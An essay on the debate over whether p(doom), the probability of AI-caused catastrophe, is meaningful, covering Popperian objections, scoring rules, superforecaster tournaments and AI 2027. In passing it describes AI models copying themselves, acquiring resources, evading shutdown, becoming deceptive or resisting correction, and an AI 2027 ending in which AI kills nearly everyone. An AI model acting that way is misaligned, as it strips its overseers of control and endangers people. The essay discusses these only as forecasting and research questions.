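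*Defending Bayes* (2025), the first of a series of replies to Deutsch and Hall, proposes that people judge explanatory theories by criticism and give credences only to particular facts and outcomes. *Defending Bayes, Part 2* (2025) adds that Deutsch and Hall are right to reject credences for theories but wrong to think we can do without them for facts. This approach works well for dice, because everyone accepts the same theory of them, but with AI people disagree about the theory as well as about outcomes.

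Suppose that one theory of advanced AI makes disaster 90% likely and its only rival makes it 1% likely. Someone who gives the first theory a credence of 10% gets:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.099

So their p(doom) is about 10%, and nearly all of it comes from their credence in the first theory. If theories cannot have credences, nobody can calculate p(doom) this way. This is the best way to extend Deutsch's argument from theories to events, but it requires that theories have no credences, and the simple refutation shows only that science does not try to maximise credence. Deutsch did make the stronger claim in passing, when he told Walker that theories don't have probabilities.

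He also told Walker about a theorem that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s, which would threaten credences in events as well if it proved what he thinks it does. Bayesians say that evidence can raise the probability of a theory. Popper and Miller split a theory H into a part that follows from the evidence E and a part that goes beyond it, "if E, then H". They proved that evidence never raises the probability of the second part and normally lowers it:

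change in P(if E, then H) = −(1 − P(H given E)) × (1 − P(E))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change can never be positive. Deutsch concludes that evidence supports only what it already implies, and that learning from experience in the Bayesian way is an illusion. He says that few people have absorbed the proof because the original papers are so condensed, and that he and a colleague have been trying for years to write a clearer version. Carroll thinks "there's a case to be made" that the theorem makes it hard to keep describing how we choose theories in the usual Bayesian terms.

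The theorem need not worry a forecaster, as an example with a coin shows. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and you will toss it ten times. Before you start, the probability of "if the first five are heads, all ten are" is 98.5%. After five heads it falls to 97.1%, as the theorem requires. But the probability that the last five tosses are heads rises from 52% to 97%, because the coin is now very probably two-headed. Popper and Miller would answer that "the last five are heads" does not go wholly beyond the evidence, because it and the evidence both imply that at least one of the two sets of five tosses is all heads. That may be right, but someone betting on the last five tosses only needs to know whether they will be heads, and the first five heads are strong evidence that they will.

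In the coin example, you know that the coin must be one of two kinds, whereas nobody has a complete list of the possibilities for AI. But that is a gap in what we know about AI rather than a flaw in the idea of credence.

### Bets and the price of safety

The usual argument for credences starts from betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and you would buy or sell it for 60 cents. Your credence in rain is then 0.6. Suppose you also price a ticket for no rain at 60 cents. Someone can sell you both for $1.20, and because exactly one will pay out, you lose 20 cents whatever the weather. If you price them at 40 cents each, someone can buy both from you for 80 cents and collect $1. You avoid a certain loss only if the two prices add up to $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and they use similar ones to argue for the other rules of probability.

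The argument assumes that you will name a single price for buying and selling. A cautious person might buy the rain ticket only below 40 cents and sell it only above 70, and nobody could exploit that. Nor does the argument tell you which price to name. A commenter on MetaFilter's *The Fundamental Power of Explanation* (2018), a discussion of Hall's plain-language summary of Deutsch's 2016 paper, made a related complaint about Hall. The commenter said that Bayes' theorem tells you how your beliefs should change with evidence, not how strongly to hold a theory in the first place. That is correct, and it means that neither the theorem nor the betting argument can give anyone a p(doom) to begin with. (A bet on extinction has the further drawback that nobody would be left to collect.)

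Still, people have to decide what to do about risks, and their decisions seem to commit them to numbers. Suppose you can pay 1 to avert a loss of 100. If the loss has probability p, you lose 100 × p on average by not paying, so paying makes sense only if:

100 × p > 1, which means p > 1%

If you pay, you seem to think the risk is above 1%, whether or not you say so. If you would pay 1 but not 5, you seem to put it between 1% and 5%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, this way of linking belief to betting led to Bayesian decision theory, which is now the dominant account of how people choose and how they should choose.

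What someone will pay for insurance doesn't by itself show how likely they think the loss is. People pay more to insure their houses than the average loss, because losing a house hurts them more than a hundred times as much as losing a hundredth of its value. Someone who pays 1% of their house's value to insure it may therefore think the risk is only 0.5% but dread the loss. A decision theorist can allow for this by measuring the loss by how much it matters to the person, but then has to infer both that and the probability from one choice.

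Popperians say that people choose in a different way. Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, sets out the method in four steps, which come to this:

1. Think of possible actions, and of reasons why each would turn out well.
2. Criticise each one as hard as you can, and get other people to do the same.
3. Go on inventing and criticising for as long as the decision deserves.
4. Do whatever best survives, and if more than one action survives, keep going until only one does.

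Masrani was answering an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which NASA tells the president that an alien craft will land within a day. Alexander argues that the president will alert the military but not the banana plantations, and so must think an attack more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani replies that the president doesn't need a probability to reject the banana plan, because it would plainly accomplish nothing. But alerting the plantations would accomplish something if the aliens had come for bananas. The president ignores that possibility because it is so far-fetched, which is hard to distinguish from thinking it improbable.

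Masrani's other example is better. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time, taking leave or changing whatever was wrong with the work. Calculating the expected value of quitting and of staying would have produced none of these suggestions, because decision theory compares the options already listed and doesn't generate new ones. Similarly, a better way to make AI safe might be more useful than a very exact estimate of the danger.

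Masrani, who researches Bayesian methods in machine learning, accepts expected value as one kind of criticism, valid when the options and outcomes are clear and people can repeat the trial many times, as in a video game. Walker put a similar distinction to Deutsch, between small worlds, where you can work out the consequences of your choices in advance, and large worlds, where you have to deal with problems as they arise. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to found Bayesian decision theory, thought it made sense only in small worlds. The future of AI is a very large world. Deutsch told Walker that he was not aware of any quarrel with Bayesian decision theory, so the case against applying it to AI comes more from Savage than from Deutsch.

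Hart and Franks (2026), in *Rethinking the Scientific Method*, object that Popper's falsificationism doesn't explain how scientists rationally accept theories and act on them. Masrani's four steps at least outline how to act. He admits that his method, like expected value, relies on vague terms and on a creativity that nobody understands, and that it faces an infinite regress because each criticism can itself be criticized.

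The method is least helpful when several policies survive criticism and time runs out. Every serious proposal about AI has something wrong with it. Slowing down may delay cures for diseases, and going ahead may be fatal. Deciding which proposal survives "best" means weighing the objections against each other, which surely involves judging how likely each bad outcome is. In the example of paying 1 to avert a loss of 100, the objection that the payment is a waste is strong if the risk is one in ten million and weak if it is one in ten.

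Expected value works badly at the other extreme, where the loss is so large that almost any probability will justify almost any expense. Even a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. We can't work out how much to spend on prevention if we can't determine the probability to within a factor of a thousand.

Rejecting credences does not settle whether to worry about AI. Masrani writes that he cares about the risks and thinks people need to act on them. He first decided to do nothing, but changed his mind because Yudkowsky, Alexander and others had successfully criticised that decision.

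## Can an unprecedented catastrophe be given a probability?

Forecasters usually answer the Popperians by pointing to their own track records. Each election or ceasefire happens only once, yet some people have put probabilities on hundreds of such events and scored well. That would be very odd if one-off events had no meaningful probabilities.

### How to grade a forecaster

The simplest check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Even Cosmos Institute, which thinks p(doom) is close to useless, accepts that some superforecasters give 17% to many different events and that about 17% of those events happen. If someone gives a single event, such as a ceasefire, a 17% chance, neither outcome can refute the figure, so we can grade only the forecaster, and only over many questions.

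A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and no help at all. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Someone who says "50%" every morning is calibrated, and so is someone who says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and leans the right way nine times in ten. Only the second is worth listening to. A scoring rule, which grades each forecast once the outcome is known, can tell them apart. The best known is the Brier score:

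score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The first forecaster gets 0.5² = 0.25 every day. The second gets 0.1² = 0.01 on nine days out of ten and 0.9² = 0.81 on the tenth, which averages 0.09.

The rule also rewards honesty. If events of some sort happen with frequency p and a forecaster always says f, the average score is:

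p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term. The term before it is zero only when f equals p, so nobody can gain by exaggerating.

### What the survivors see

Anyone alive in 2100 to score forecasts of human extinction by that date will find that it didn't happen. A forecaster who gave extinction a 10% probability will score 0.01, one who gave it 50% will score 0.25, and one who gave it 0% will get a perfect score of 0. They would get the same scores if the true risk had been 60% and we had been lucky. The lowest probability therefore always gets the best score, whether or not it was sensible.

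A p(doom) of 30% would have a Brier score of 0.49 if everyone died, and the only problem is that nobody would be alive to calculate it. Cosmos Institute therefore goes too far when it concludes that such a forecast can't be wrong about the world and so gives us no information about it. One result can't refute a 30% forecast of a ceasefire either, so we look at the forecaster's other forecasts. We can do the same with someone who forecasts extinction, but how much we learn depends on whether skill at forecasting events like ceasefires carries over to extinction.

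Cosmos Institute has good reasons to doubt that an unprecedented catastrophe can be given a probability. Superforecasters earn their records on questions with short horizons and a history of similar events, and they can correct themselves as results come in. Questions about extinction offer none of these advantages. It is also unclear which history to use. AI-caused extinction could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different starting figure. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this "reference class problem" affects people who treat probability as personal belief just as much as those who count frequencies. Forecasters face it with ceasefires too, but there they can try several reference classes and find out which works best.

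Forecasts of small probabilities are hard to grade even when everybody survives. If a type of event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 3% will have an average squared error only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 higher than one who always says 1%. It would take roughly 400 independent questions to distinguish that difference from luck.

### The debates on Doom Debates

Liron Shapira, who became convinced of AI doom when he read Yudkowsky in 2007, asks every guest on his show *Doom Debates* for a p(doom). Hall was a guest in 2025. Earlier that year, he devoted an episode of ToKCast, "On the Evolution of Reason", to the habit of holding beliefs by degrees. The episode notes describe this habit as "an important improvement on more primitive ways of thinking", but Hall argues that knowing is binary and that reason is more than feeling. By that account, someone who states a p(doom) is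 reporting how strongly they feel.

Shapira had already heard a similar objection from Masrani and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics and machine learning who hosts the podcast *Increments* with Masrani. Doom Debates released their debate, *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, on 8 November 2024. Chugg declined to give a number because it would "vary so wildly from day to day" and he would not be willing to defend or bet on it. Masrani said he had a principle against putting numbers on his beliefs, but he classed AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. When Shapira asked whether he would at least say if the chance of human extinction from all causes within a century was more than one in a million, Masrani replied, "Numbers are meaningless."

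Like Hall, Chugg made an exception for asteroids, because we have counts of them and physical explanations of how they move. He said nobody has a good statistical model of geopolitics.

Shapira then asked, without using numbers, whether humanity was walking on a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani said solid. Shapira asked whether he would have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban missile crisis. "Not in that circumstance, no," said Masrani, but he kept his answer for the present day. According to *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, he was willing to say how strongly he believed something, but he objected to numbers because they allow "fallacious comparisons between things that should not be compared."

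This position is harder to hold than it sounds. Masrani had just compared AI doom with the Rapture, and Chugg said he worried about conflicts that "increase the likelihood of nuclear war". Both, then, think some disasters are more likely than others. Someone who makes comparisons of that kind can also compare extinction with coin flips. Is extinction this century more or less likely than ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024), or than twenty (about one in a million)? A person who answers "less" to the first and "more" to the second has placed the probability between those two figures. Masrani could refuse to make the comparison or say he can't tell, and then the range would be very wide. That is a good reason not to say "10%", but it doesn't make the question meaningless.

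The evidence about long-range forecasts supports the Popperians. Masrani argued that forecasts stop being calibrated more than a year ahead, relying on data linked in the show notes. One of the guests also said that probability is a poor tool for the future because the future is "chaotic and unpredictable". A commenter below the transcript replied that this depends on how far ahead the future is, which seems right. Weather forecasters do well for tomorrow and use the seasonal average for a day next year, but there is no such average for the arrival of superhuman AI.

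### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to estimate the probability of human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams, where each group tried to persuade the other. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, at several dates up to 2100.

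*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the results. The experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the tournament's report gives medians of 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters. The AI experts' median is about eight times higher, but if humanity survives, both Brier scores will be close to zero, at 0.0009 and 0.00001.

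Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the figures could be too high or too low. The superforecasters may know too little about the subject, and the experts may be biased towards the dangers they study. He wants the numbers on record so that people in a policy debate can say where they disagree with them, much as economists have used surveys of expected inflation since the 1960s.

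Some of the tournament's questions had short horizons, and the institute later scored the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

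The experts were less wrong about the speed of AI, but they may not be nearer the truth about extinction. A follow-up study suggests that speed explains less of the disagreement than one would expect. The institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at about 25% and the others at about 0.1%. The two groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments well, but their estimates of the extinction risk barely changed.

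The organisers had hoped to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. On average, the answer to the best question would narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point. One example shows why. The question was whether independent evaluators would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance of happening. Without that finding, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%, so they expect the answer to change their estimate very little.

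Rodriguez and Harris also report a surprising agreement. When asked how likely a broader set of disasters was over the next thousand years, a set that included AI causing the loss of at least half the population, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Popperians will find the thousand-year figures absurd, and it's hard to disagree, since nobody in 1026 could have said anything useful about nuclear weapons. But the answers show that many sceptics are not relying on a confident belief that people will make AI safe.

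### Kokotajlo's forecasts

People defending *AI 2027* often cite Daniel Kokotajlo's record first. Hall discussed Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in the last of his five episodes on the scenario. The forecast is a year-by-year story with few probabilities, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Kokotajlo rightly expected that chatbots would become a mass product and that 2026 would be the year AI assistants became properly useful. He underestimated progress at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. He expected AI to match human experts at it in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was beating most human players online by late 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories more than they have.

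*AI 2027* forecast that AI would start taking jobs by late 2026, and that junior programmers would struggle while people who could manage teams of AIs did very well. In the podcast episode *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, Shapira talks to a programmer who lost his job at a large technology company and found the job market a "hellscape". Shapira, who owns his company, says he now benefits from AI writing code and from not having to hire anyone. Their accounts fit the scenario well, but they are only two people's experiences. The programmer was also senior, not junior, and he blamed AI only indirectly, because his employer needed money to invest in it.

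The real tests of *AI 2027* are still to come. In its scenario, AI becomes superhuman at programming in 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everybody in 2030, and in the other, the leading company slows down and humanity survives. Both endings share every event up to the autumn of 2027. So even if each of those events happened on the day given, showing that its authors understand AI progress very well, we would still have no idea which ending to expect.

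Someone who keeps being right about what AI can do next probably understands the technology better than someone who keeps being surprised. Some arguments for calm also depend on AI progress stalling, and the past few years have weakened them. But many people expect very capable AI and no catastrophe, and Kokotajlo's record is not evidence against their view.

### "Non-canonical" probabilities

The two endings of *AI 2027* illustrate a 2026 argument that accepts Bayesian reasoning but concludes that nobody should trust a precise p(doom). In this argument, a probability is canonical if the evidence pushes all reasonable ways of looking at the problem towards roughly the same figure. A probability of extinction by AI is "non-canonical" because people can reason flawlessly from the same evidence and still reach very different figures.

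Estimates of AI doom differ because people disagree about the mechanism, not because the event would be unprecedented. If astronomers on a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw a moon-sized one heading straight for them, their estimates would soon agree, because they know how bodies move and what collisions do. Deutsch would say that the astronomers have a good explanation and the AI forecasters don't, so this argument comes close to his conclusion while still using credences.

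The mathematics comes from Bayes' theorem, written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is on one theory divided by how probable it is on the other. When the evidence is equally probable on both, the ratio is 1 and credences don't change. Suppose advanced AI probably ends in disaster on one theory and probably doesn't on another. One person gives the first theory a probability of 10%, and another gives it 80%. If each year without a disaster is 1.1 times as likely on the second theory as on the first, their credences fall to 9% and 78% after one such year, and to 4% and 61% after ten. By then, the decisions that matter may be long past.

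People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. Shapira and his unemployed guest agree that AI has transformed programming. Shapira thinks it will soon outclass humans, while his guest sees "parroting of intelligence" and worries about a financial bubble.

Vague definitions make it even harder to assign a probability to doom. Extinction is a clear outcome, but some people also include in p(doom) any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could observe that such a loss was permanent, because a recovery might always come later, so two people could watch the same future and disagree about whether it counted as doom.

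All this is persuasive as an account of the present, but evidence could still separate the theories. Cosmos Institute lists several questions that safety researchers already test, such as whether particular ways of training a model make it deceptive, and whether models resist correction once they are capable enough. People who expect disaster and people who don't will often predict different results, and then the likelihood ratio isn't 1. It is harder to get from such results to a probability of extinction. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could feed hospital admissions into models and check the models against deaths, but no comparable model connects deception in a chatbot to human extinction.

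The argument's proposed remedy is for the two sides to name an event that would have to precede a disaster, and to agree in advance whether it should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. The institute's 22 participants had already tried something very similar. Their question about self-copying AI met that standard, since a positive finding would have alarmed both groups and required the sceptics to raise their estimate of the risk tenfold. It closed little of the gap between the groups because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

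### Too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their view, an estimate deserves a government's attention if it comes from counting past cases or from a well-tested model, and p(doom) comes from neither. Their argument doesn't depend on Popper or on whether credences exist. They recommend that governments choose measures that would do some good across a wide range of possible risk levels, even if the risk is negligible.

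Cosmos Institute points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability for the next pandemic. They can also start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and commit more only as evidence comes in.

Shapira's bridge example is a fair reply to Narayanan and Kapoor as well as to Masrani. A person deciding whether to cross doesn't need to know if the chance of collapse is 5% or 15%, but does need to know whether the bridge is rickety, which is already a rough probability. Measures that are worthwhile at any level of risk are easy to support. The difficult proposals, such as halting the most advanced research, have such serious downsides that they make sense only if the danger is considerable, and a government that rejects them is also relying on an estimate of that danger.

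Shapira applies his own estimate to his personal spending. He told the programmer that he has a big house and hasn't saved much, and that with a high p(doom) "it's worth shifting some consumption into the present", though he admitted that this was a good rationalization. The same reasoning would work about as well at 20% as at 80%, so his spending doesn't depend on having the right number. But for a government deciding whether to halt AI research, the difference between 0.1% and 10% matters, and that is roughly the gap between the tournament's forecasters and the people who publicly worry about AI doom.
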